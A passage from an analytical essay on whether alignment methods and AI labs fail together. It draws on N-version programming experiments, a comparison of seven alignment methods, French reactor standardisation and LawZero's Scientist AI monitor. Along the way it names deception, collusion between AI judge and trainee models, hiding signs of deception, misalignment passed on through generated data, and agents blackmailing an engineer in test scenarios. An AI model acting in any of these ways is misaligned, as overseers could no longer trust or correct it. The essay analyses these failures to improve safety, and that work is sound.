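The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's conditions nearly guarantee its conclusion. The pool is so large that the "best" group consists entirely of copies of one person, who all get stuck in the same places. The theorem also assumes that for every imperfect solution, somebody in the pool can improve it, and a large enough random group will include that person. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a real team would gain by swapping able members for random ones.

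Both conditions are doubtful in alignment. If nobody in the field can see past a shared blind spot, a random group of its members can't either. Hong and Page also assume that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. The example of Ann and Ben still gives a lab a reason to hire someone with a weaker overall record if that person is good at something its current staff can't do. A different background is useful to the extent that it brings such a skill.

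### Reasons to worry less

Alignment researchers can reply that they hardly agree on anything. The host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded from his interview with Kidd that even the best-informed people disagree a great deal, and that the only position one can confidently defend is to back a range of research. Kidd likens MATS to an index fund for the same reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero, but this doesn't show disagreement within the field because LeCun is a prominent critic of it.

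Disagreements among alignment researchers reduce correlated failures only if they lead researchers to use different methods. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and another who puts it at 50% may rely on the same monitor. Researchers who disagree about whether a method is sufficient may still agree on what it can detect.

Another reply is that researchers may share assumptions because the assumptions are true, just as engineers all use the same laws of mechanics. The danger is shared errors. Kim and colleagues could count these for language models by using an answer key, but nobody has one for alignment researchers. The figures on donors and fellowships therefore show how errors could spread through the field, but not that the field's errors are correlated.

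A small field also needs shared definitions and tests so that researchers can check one another's work. Kitcher's model gives a further reason not to spread a small workforce over too many methods. The case for sharing is strongest for vocabulary and basic tools, since two teams can agree on what "deception" means and still look for it in different ways.

### When AI models do the research

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that, judged by money and staff, the field's main strategy is to build AI that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up other AI research. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Some researchers think this can't work, because any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd considers coding assistants a counterexample, at least for software engineering, but acknowledges that alignment may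 require better research judgement than they have.

AI labour could make the field more varied. Kidd suggests it might shorten projects that would take people decades, which would make slow and unfashionable approaches worth starting now. In Kitcher's model, a larger workforce also makes the weaker method more worth staffing. AI agents also have no careers to risk on unpopular ideas. But if the extra workers are all copies of a few models, they may make the same mistakes whichever method they work on. Different companies' models are highly correlated on forecasting questions, which suggests that using several suppliers would only partly solve this.

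Direct evidence about the models' research ideas is sparse and somewhat dated. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a Claude model generate 4,000 ideas on a research topic, and only about 200 were not duplicates. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers were variations on time as a river or a weaver. Neither experiment compared alignment proposals from different companies' current models, which would more directly test whether AI researchers will overlook the same things.

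AI models that generate training data can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Misalignment spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering. The effect occurred only when the two models shared a base model, so a lab could prevent it by generating its data with a model with a different base. That would not stop visible faults, such as flattery, from spreading.

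## Whether different methods fail independently

Choosing a different base model, hiring outside the usual circle and funding an unfashionable method all rest on the assumption that things made in different ways fail on different occasions. Software engineers have tested this assumption. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one case in a thousand, and fail independently, the majority will be wrong on only about three cases in a million.

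### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students to write the same program without discussing it with one another. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, a simplified part of a missile defence system, read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions (such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the versions.

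The 27 versions then ran on a million random cases. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases.

If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases on which eight versions failed. Similar teaching at one university can't explain this, because the common faults involved versions from both universities.

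Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

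About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions. One possible reason is that compilers and tests catch careless slips but miss common misconceptions. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with reactor shutdown programs. Defects in the specification, which can mislead every team, caused 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. If AI safety testing works the same way, the faults that survive it will be shared more often than the faults it removes.

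Using several versions still greatly reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the figure for a pair would have been about 0.4. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a majority vote among three versions cut the average failure rate 19-fold. With independent failures, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

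Despite these gains, it's unclear whether several ordinary versions are better than one excellent one. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that they are, and that the advantage grows as the required reliability rises. Littlewood and colleagues found the evidence mixed. When they removed the worst of the 27 versions one by one, the benefit of voting fluctuated but was generally larger among the better versions that remained. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions, the benefit ranged from twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the testers simulated, and it tended to be smaller where the versions were more reliable.

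### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process", not N-version programming as they practised it. They thought the program was too small and the testing too light, and expected a rigorous process to remove most of the faults. In their own experiment, teams had written six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance testing, only one pair was identical.

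In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Counting identical faults, as UCLA did, does not test independence, because versions can fail on the same case through different faults. The UCLA teams had worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, so their programs had less room to differ. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had repeated the analysis on its own 20 versions and also rejected independence.

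Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, since their critics had no statistical test to counter the result. But Avizienis was right that the development process matters. Bishop reports a later experiment that controlled the specification more closely and tested the versions much more heavily, and 11 of the 12 versions ended up with no known faults. When most versions are faultless, a majority vote is rarely wrong, whether or not the remaining faults are related.

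Bishop also suspects that the missile program was close to a worst case. It has many steps of the form "true if any of these conditions is true". A mistake about one condition can change the result of such a step only when all the other conditions are false, which depends on the input. Versions with unrelated mistakes will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Their critics thought they had claimed more, but they did not say that the technique was useless.

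### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why separate versions fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on case x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen case is the average of this over all cases:

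P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written versions failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same case would be the square of the average failure probability. Variance in difficulty between cases adds to that probability. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, and otherwise positive, so in practice separately written versions should fail together more often than independent ones.

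Suppose θ, the chance that a version fails on a given case, is 0.01 for 90% of cases and 0.5 for the other 10%. Each version then fails on 5.9% of cases. If failures were independent, both versions would fail on 0.35% of cases, but the true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as high. When one version fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to 43%, even though the programmers have not influenced each other.

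The gap widens with more versions. Five would all fail together on 0.31% of cases, compared with 0.00007% under independence. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard cases, so tests made up mainly of easy ones would greatly understate the risk. An attacker who can look for hard cases would have a 25% chance of defeating two versions at once, far higher than with randomly chosen cases.

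The formula also covers people who think alike. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that developers who went to similar schools and read the same reference books may have the same blind spots. In the formula, these shared blind spots are cases with a high θ, and they produce joint failures even if the teams never communicate. A mistaken assumption common among alignment researchers would have the same effect.

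### When different methods do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If a version made by method A fails on case x with probability θA(x), and one made by method B with probability θB(x), then

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

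The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those cases tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

In the table, 10% of cases are hard for each method, and it fails half the time on those and 1% of the time on the rest. Each method alone still fails 5.9% of the time, and only the overlap between their hard cases changes.

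| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| One in ten, as chance would give | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

If two methods have no hard cases in common, an attacker who picks the best case for defeating both succeeds 0.5% of the time instead of 25%. But methods that look quite different can still share half their hard cases, and then most of the possible benefit is lost.

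Adding a poor method to a good one can be useful if they tend to fail on different cases. Suppose 20% of cases were hard for method B, and none of those were hard for method A. B would fail on 10.8% of cases, nearly twice as often as A, but A and B would fail together on only 0.16%, compared with 2.5% for two versions made by method A. This is why Dung and Mai are interested in unusual but less reliable techniques.

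Bishop gives a real example of failures that never coincide. In a follow-up to a European project on reactor protection software, researchers took versions of the software with known faults and switched the faults on one at a time. For some pairs of faults, the two versions never failed together, because one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely, but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. If a pair fails only when both versions fail, using two equally good methods instead of one should therefore not make it less reliable, and may make it more reliable.

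That reassurance assumes the teams work in isolation, but AI labs don't. Salako and Strigini extended the model to include influences that reach both teams, and found that these can raise or lower the chance of a joint failure. For instance, a correction to the specification may remove a mistake from both versions but also give both teams the same wrong idea of how to solve the problem. They conclude that complete isolation isn't always best, because the improvement in each version can outweigh the added correlation. The same trade-off applies when one lab tells others about a failure and suggests a fix.

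### Flight-control computers

Airbus has used separately written programs in aircraft for decades. On the A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The system continuously compares their outputs and disconnects if the difference stays above a set limit for too long. Backup procedures then allow the crew to keep flying and land safely. Bishop describes a later Airbus design in which computers work in pairs, with one checking the other. If the two disagree, that pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over.

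Boeing decided against having separate teams each write a version of the 777's application software. According to Salako and Strigini, the argument was that keeping the teams apart would hinder communication during development and so make the system less dependable. Boeing ran one program on several makes of processor, which guards against a defective chip design but not against a mistake in the program. Nobody has flown airliners that differ only in whether they use separately written software, so we can't tell from the safety record whether Boeing made the better choice.

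When the computers in the Airbus design disagree, the system can respond safely without working out which of them is right. Swedish State Railways applied the same idea to trains around Gothenburg, where the signals turn red if two programs give different results. A lab could stop an AI agent and call a person whenever two different kinds of monitor disagree about what the agent is doing. This would fail if both monitors missed the same problem, because they would then agree.

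Writing several versions of a program separately doesn't protect against a mistake in their shared specification, because every version will implement the mistake. Bishop therefore prefers protections that work on different principles where possible. A nuclear plant can stop its reactor with control rods or with water containing boron, and Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism. An AI developer might similarly combine training a model not to hack with running it on a network that has no outside connection.

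### Programs written by language models

AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification and AI models in place of the students. They asked 23 models from several companies, working through five coding tools, to write the program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

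The results were similar to those for the students. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. This comparison understates the similarity between the versions' failures, because most of the expected 115 come from one very poor version that failed 10,469 times.

Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the program's conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger than necessary if the points form a long, flat triangle. Using a different tool did little to prevent the mistake. Among pairs of faulty versions, 55% of those from different tools failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of those from the same tool. Changing the programming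 language didn't remove the problem either.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures each. Since the shared mistake caused roughly 419 failures, voting had removed almost all the individual mistakes but had little effect on the shared one. Quality could also replace variety here, since none of the 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex tool failed, but a developer could not have known that before the large test.

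The experiment covers one small programming task, with one attempt for each combination of model, tool and language. The specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data. Still, the models came from competing companies and wrote in different languages, and many of them took the same wrong shortcut. If several labs use AI agents to write their monitoring software, the same bug may still appear in all of it, even if the agents come from different suppliers.

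### Seven alignment methods and seven ways to fail

Nobody has yet tested experimentally whether alignment methods fail independently, as Knight and Leveson did for programs. The nearest substitute is a theoretical analysis by Dung and Mai, who judged which of seven conditions would be likely to make each of seven alignment methods fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, they roughly identified where each method's θ, its probability of failure, is high.

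RLHF and RLAIF are two of the seven. The others are:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outdo its teacher.
- Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress it.
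- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act on goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result and then repeats the process.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the method.

| Method | Developers won't bear the cost | Very high or suddenly rising ability | Early deception | Collusion between AI systems | Emergent misalignment | Work as hard to judge as to do | Dangerous generalisation |
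|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

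The top three rows are almost identical. These methods take little extra work because they fit the usual sequence of pretraining, supervised examples and feedback, and for the same reason they share nearly all their weaknesses. RLHF avoids collusion only because people give the ratings. When an AI model gives them, the model in training and its judge might cooperate against the developer. On this analysis, a lab that used all three methods would have hardly any more protection than with RLHF alone.

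Representation engineering has fewer weaknesses because it works on a model's internal activity and does not depend on anyone judging the model's answers. For example, it might suppress the "evil" characters that seem to cause emergent misalignment. But a model that learned to deceive during pretraining might also mislead the researchers who examine it, and training a model against signs of deception could teach it to hide them better.

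Debate has five definite weaknesses but avoids early deception, since a debater gains by exposing its opponent's lies. It therefore complements representation engineering well, because only dangerous generalisation would make both fail. By this reckoning, RLHF would add nothing to representation engineering, because it shares both of that method's weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into the usual training process. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which private labs have little reason to pursue because of the safety tax. Their other priority is understanding how alignment training generalises, since six of the seven methods can fail if it generalises dangerously.

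The table's reliability depends on the judgments in it, and some of them differ from those in the paper's text. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two. The text also treats very high ability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear.

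A "yes" also doesn't measure how likely a condition is or how often the method would fail under it. Human raters and AI raters will both struggle if work becomes too hard to judge, but perhaps not at the same point, so RLHF and RLAIF might fail together less often than their rows suggest. Conversely, methods with no "yes" in common could share a weakness that isn't on the list. Scientist AI and iterated amplification may look good partly because nobody has built a leading model with either, whereas years of use have exposed RLHF's faults.

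Researchers could replace some of these judgments with measurements. They could train copies of one base model by different methods, give all of them the same large set of difficult situations, and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent. This would show whether debate and representation engineering tend to fail in different situations, as the table implies, but it would not settle how the methods behave in models far more capable than today's.

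### From layers to labs

Dung and Mai were writing about layers of protection, but their table is also relevant to separate labs. If each of the six conditions other than cost defeats every method marked "yes" for it, a lab that combines debate with representation engineering fails under one of the six. When one lab relies on debate alone and another on representation engineering alone, each of the six conditions defeats at least one of them. Two labs that both rely on representation engineering alone fail under only two.

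Dividing the methods between labs is therefore the worst of these arrangements if one lab's failure is enough for catastrophe. If both labs have to fail, dividing the methods works as well as layering them, because only dangerous generalisation defeats both methods.

The table also helps show which choices would add variety. If one lab uses RLHF and another uses RLAIF, a third would add more independence by relying on interpretability or debate than by developing its own version of feedback training. Under the all-failure condition, the most worrying weakness is one that defeats every layer at every lab. Dangerous generalisation is the leading candidate, and labs could not avoid it by choosing different methods from the six that have it.

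## What deliberate diversity costs

If labs deliberately used different methods to avoid failing together, they would face four main drawbacks. At least one lab would have to use a method that looks worse than the best available. The labs would divide their experience between several designs, so each design would improve more slowly. Safety researchers, who are already scarce, would have more methods to cover. Tools that work with one approach might not work with another.

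### The weakest lab

A worse method does the most harm when one lab's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose four labs each have a 2% chance of a catastrophic failure and a fifth has a 30% chance. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.7, or 35%. If the fifth lab adopts the others' practices and cuts its risk to 2%, the total falls to 10%. If the other four instead eliminated their own risk entirely, the total would fall only to 30%.

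Variety among the leaders doesn't help either. If all four always failed together, the chance of at least one failure among the five labs would be 31%, slightly lower than the 35% when they fail independently. Spreading good practice to the laggard would help far more, even if it gave every lab the same blind spot. The total risk would return to 35% only if the shared method had a 29% chance of failing at every lab at once.

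If a catastrophe requires all five labs to fail, the laggard has little effect on the risk. The chance of all five failing independently is about one in 21 million. If they shared a method with a 1% chance of failing everywhere, the chance of all five failing would rise to 1%.

A lab that deliberately chose an unusual method would probably not be as far behind as the laggard in this example. If five labs each have a 2% risk of failure, each percentage point of extra risk that one lab accepts adds about 0.9 points to the chance that at least one fails. If that lab's method raised its own risk to 5%, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 9.6% to 12.4%.

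The example also assumes that the laggard is dangerous because of its method. A lab that skips tests to save time may stay dangerous whatever method it adopts. A careless lab is most likely to accept practices that take little money or effort, and Dung and Mai found that alignment methods of this kind share nearly all their weaknesses. The practices that spread most easily to the weakest lab may therefore also be the most likely to fail at every lab.

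### Standard and varied reactors

Nuclear power provides some measurements of what variety costs, because France and the United States built their reactors differently. Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* reports that by 2000 France had built 58 pressurised water reactors, based on proven American designs licensed from Westinghouse. One utility, EDF, ordered them all and supervised their construction. American utilities ordered a wider range of designs, and many different firms supervised the work.

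In *Standardization, diversity and learning*, David and Rothwell (1996) treated the choice between standardisation and diversity as a trade-off between two kinds of learning. A firm gets better at building a design by repeating it, while an industry that builds several designs can learn from their differences. They argued that a lack of standardisation had sharply raised American construction costs.

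*Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compared the two countries using French cost data that had recently become public. The table gives costs in 2010 euros.

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average construction time | 6.5 years | 9.3 years |
| Average uniformity of models under construction (1 = all the same) | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Average number of reactors of the same model that the builder had already completed | 9.1 | 2.1 |
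| Change in cost per megawatt | €0.9 million (1980) to €2.2 million (2000) | €0.6 million (1972) to €8.5 million (1989) |

The uniformity index is the sum of the squares of each reactor model's share of the reactors under construction. Two equally common models would give 0.5, and seven would give about 0.14.

These figures alone exaggerate the benefit of standard designs. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 delayed American construction but did not significantly affect France's, and the €8.5 million figure comes from a single very expensive reactor. After allowing for the accident, reactor size, wages and other factors, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated that a builder's second reactor of a given model cost 12.4% less than its first. Their formula implies a saving closer to 8% when experience doubles, but either saving is substantial for projects of this size.

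Builders gained nothing measurable from other firms' completed reactors of the same model. Experience with different models was associated with longer construction times, which raised costs. Construction also took longer when a country was building many models at once, perhaps because the safety regulator had to assess each of them. The same pattern appeared among nearly 300 reactors in six countries.

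Standard designs didn't guarantee quick or cheap construction, though. Britain had the most uniform programme of the six countries and still took 8.6 years per reactor on average. French costs more than doubled over 20 years, and Grubler has argued that France got worse at building reactors as it gained experience. Some of the extra cost may have paid for safety improvements. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that reactors became more expensive as nuclear patents accumulated, which they attribute to innovations that made reactors safer but more complex.

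The lack of learning between firms is a warning for labs. Airlines pool what they learn, but a lab that copies a competitor's training method from a paper doesn't get the staff who know how it goes wrong. It could inherit the method's blind spots with little of the competitor's skill in using it. To bring the weakest lab down to 2%, the leaders would probably have to share practical experience as well as the method.

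### Cracks in the French fleet

In late 2021 EDF found cracks in pipes at its Civaux 1 reactor, and then at Penly 1. The pipes belonged to the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water to the reactor in an emergency. According to ASN, then France's nuclear regulator, nobody had expected this kind of damage, known as stress corrosion, because engineers considered the stainless steel pipes resistant to it. The cracks were so hard to detect that EDF had to develop a new ultrasonic inspection to measure their depth.

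EDF shut down about fifteen reactors for inspection or extended their outages, ASN reports. Other reactors were already offline for maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. On 28 August 2022 nearly 65% of the fleet was unavailable, according to the *France 2022 Electricity Review* (2023) by RTE, the national grid operator. Availability averaged 54% over the year, compared with 73% in 2015–2019. The reactors generated 279 terawatt-hours, 82 fewer than in 2021 and the lowest total since 1988. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* attributes the fall mainly to stress corrosion.

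France had no power cuts. RTE credits lower demand and continued trade with neighbouring countries, which made France a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. But the outages coincided with a severe drought, which reduced hydropower, and with soaring gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. World Nuclear News attributes EDF's record loss in France to the outages (*EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages*). Only 30 of EDF's 56 reactors were operating on 1 November 2022, although 43 were running by early 2023, according to its *Annual Results 2022 Management Report* (2023).

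The lost output was small when averaged over decades. France's nuclear fleet generated about 120 terawatt-hours less in 2022 than its average for the previous 20 years, a shortfall equal to 1.5% of its total output over those 20 years. A country could reasonably accept such a loss for cheaper reactors if it had another source of electricity for the bad year. ASN had been urging France since 2013 to keep enough spare capacity for a fault that affected several reactors at once.

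ASNR, which has since replaced ASN, says a standard fleet gives EDF and the regulator extensive experience with its reactors, but also means that a flaw in design, manufacturing or maintenance could affect them all. ASNR considers sufficient margins in the electricity system essential.

The differences between the reactors may have limited the damage. The sixteen most susceptible reactors belonged to two newer designs, and their pipe layout was one of the main reasons they were susceptible. None of the 32 reactors in the smaller 900-megawatt series was among them. But similarity made repairs easier. EDF decided to replace the same pipes at every reactor of one affected design, so it could plan the work as a series.

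EDF found the cracks during periodic inspections, before they caused an accident. If a pipe had broken and led to a serious release of radiation, the lost electricity would have been a minor part of the damage. The French experience therefore supports standard designs only where inspectors can find a common flaw in time and operators can do without the affected units during a shutdown.

### Scientist AI and the safety tax

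An unusual alignment method can cost a lab more than an unusual reactor costs a utility, because the resulting model may not do what customers want. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own. Its developer is LawZero, a nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a predictor would work. Software first rewrites the training text to separate what people claimed from what is true. For example, "this drug is safe" becomes "a forum user wrote that this drug is safe". The model then learns to explain why people wrote what they did, and one possible explanation is that the drug is safe. Its developers never reward it for the effects of its answers, so training gives it no direct reason to manipulate anyone. Separate code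 controls how its predictions are used and withholds an answer if the model predicts that releasing it would be too dangerous.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training might start from were sorted by how well they meet the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward them. Their claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse,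 honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

The restriction meant to make the system safe also makes it less competitive, because it rules out the kinds of reinforcement learning that reward a model for the effects of its outputs, which are useful for training agents. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, and they consider this safety tax the proposal's central weakness.

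LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) maintains that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, there could still be a safety tax, because a predictor might be as accurate as its data and computing power allow and still be less useful to a software company than an agent that writes and runs code. The method is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list what the software that rewrites the training text must do but don't provide a complete algorithm for it.

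Governments have begun to pay some of these costs. LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will help establish a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Dung and Mai had recommended this kind of public funding.

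LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. This should lower the safety tax, because a lab could keep its own model and add a monitor that works on a different principle. But a monitor much less capable than the model it monitors may miss dangerous actions, and if every lab used the same monitor, they would all share its blind spots.

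### Too few people and the wrong tools

Suppose 20 safety researchers each have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in a method they examine. If five labs share one flawed method and all 20 researchers examine it, there is a 12% chance that nobody finds the flaw. If the labs use five different methods, each with its own flaw, and four researchers examine each method, any given flaw has a 66% chance of going unnoticed, and at least one lab almost certainly has an undetected flaw.

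The chance that all five flaws escape notice is still 12%, the same as for the shared method. In this example, spreading the researchers out is much worse under the any-failure condition and no better under the all-failure condition. The result would favour variety more if the 20 researchers tended to overlook the same things, because adding people to one method would then help less.

The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, by the lower of the two estimates already mentioned. Dividing all of them equally among five alignment methods would give each method 220 people, and the real number would be smaller because not everyone in the field works on alignment methods. LawZero had only about 30 employees in 2026. In October that year, Bengio (2026) urged people who prioritise safety, in an open letter, to leave the frontier labs. If they joined LawZero, Scientist AI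 would gain researchers, but fewer people would be checking the models that the public already uses.

New methods can also leave researchers without suitable tools. The leading labs mostly use transformers, so an interpretability technique that works at one lab is worth trying at another. Researchers usually still have to search each new model for the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. If a lab adopted a very different architecture, researchers might also have to develop new techniques.

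Tests that use only prompts and answers transfer more easily, but they may no longer be relevant. The scenarios that led agents to blackmail an engineer, for example, would reveal little about a system that only estimates probabilities. Scientist AI is supposed to compensate by stating the explanations behind its predictions in ordinary language, so that people could check them. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system might hold some beliefs it can't express this way.

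### Variety as an investment

One reply to all these objections is that nobody yet knows which alignment method will work best on much more capable models. If every lab uses the current favourite, the field may never find out whether another would have been better. A research community can also abandon a good method after a few unlucky results, and the method gets a second chance if another group is still working on it.

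Nuclear power may be an example of an industry that settled too early. The economist Robin Cowan argued that light water reactors, the type France built, came to dominate the market even though people considered other types superior. His explanation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011), is that the US Navy had developed light water reactors for submarines, which gave them a large head start when utilities began to order reactors. By the time other types were ready, light water was too well established to displace. It is hard to know how much this cost, because nobody built the alternatives often enough to learn how cheap they could become. RLHF could keep its lead for a similar reason, since labs have far more practice with it than with debate or Scientist AI.

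A simple example shows when experimenting saves money. Suppose a country can choose between two untested reactor designs. Each design is equally likely to cost €4 billion or €6 billion per reactor, and the country can only find out which by building one. The first reactor of each design costs an extra €1 billion. The table shows the average total cost of three plans.

| Plan | Three reactors | Ten reactors |
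|---|---|---|
| Choose one design at the start | €16 billion | €51 billion |
| Build one of each, then repeat the cheaper | €16.5 billion | €48 billion |
| Keep building both | €17 billion | €52 billion |

Trying both designs is worthwhile for a programme of ten reactors but not for one of three. Continuing to build both is the most expensive plan in either case, although a country might still pay for it as insurance against a flaw like the French cracks. On cost alone, the best plan for a long programme is to try different designs early and standardise once the results are known. If labs are only a generation or two away from models that could cause a catastrophe, their situation may be closer to that of the three-reactor programme.

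To learn from variety, someone also has to compare the results. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* describes how China was building eight reactors from vendors in four countries around 2000. The mix arose partly from financing difficulties, not from a plan to find out which design was best. Labs that differ only because they keep their methods secret would similarly have the drawbacks of variety but learn little from it.

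France, by contrast, got some of the benefit of variety without doing the experimenting itself, since American companies had already tried out the designs it used. Alignment research has the same incentive problem. If one lab spends years on an unusual method and publishes the results, its competitors can use whatever works and avoid whatever doesn't. Each lab therefore has reason to let others experiment, which strengthens the case for public funding of projects like LawZero.

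The comparison with reactors has two weaknesses. A utility knows what a reactor cost once it is finished, but a lab may not be able to tell whether an alignment method worked. An experiment could also cause the disaster it was meant to help prevent. Under the any-failure condition, first trying an unproven method on a frontier model that can act freely would be reckless. Trying it on smaller models, or as an extra monitor, is much less dangerous, although a method that works on a small model may fail on a more capable one.

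## How the form of a safety standard affects diversity

A lab can use an unusual alignment method only if the rules it works under allow it. Safety rules take three main forms. A prescriptive standard specifies the method a firm must use. A performance-based standard sets the required result and leaves the method open. A management-based standard requires the firm to make, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish the three by whether the regulator steps in when the firm plans, when it acts, or when its output appears.

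### Three rules against one danger

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping anyone carry out a biological attack. It could write any of these rules.

| Form | What the rule might read | What a lab may vary | What the regulator must measure | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
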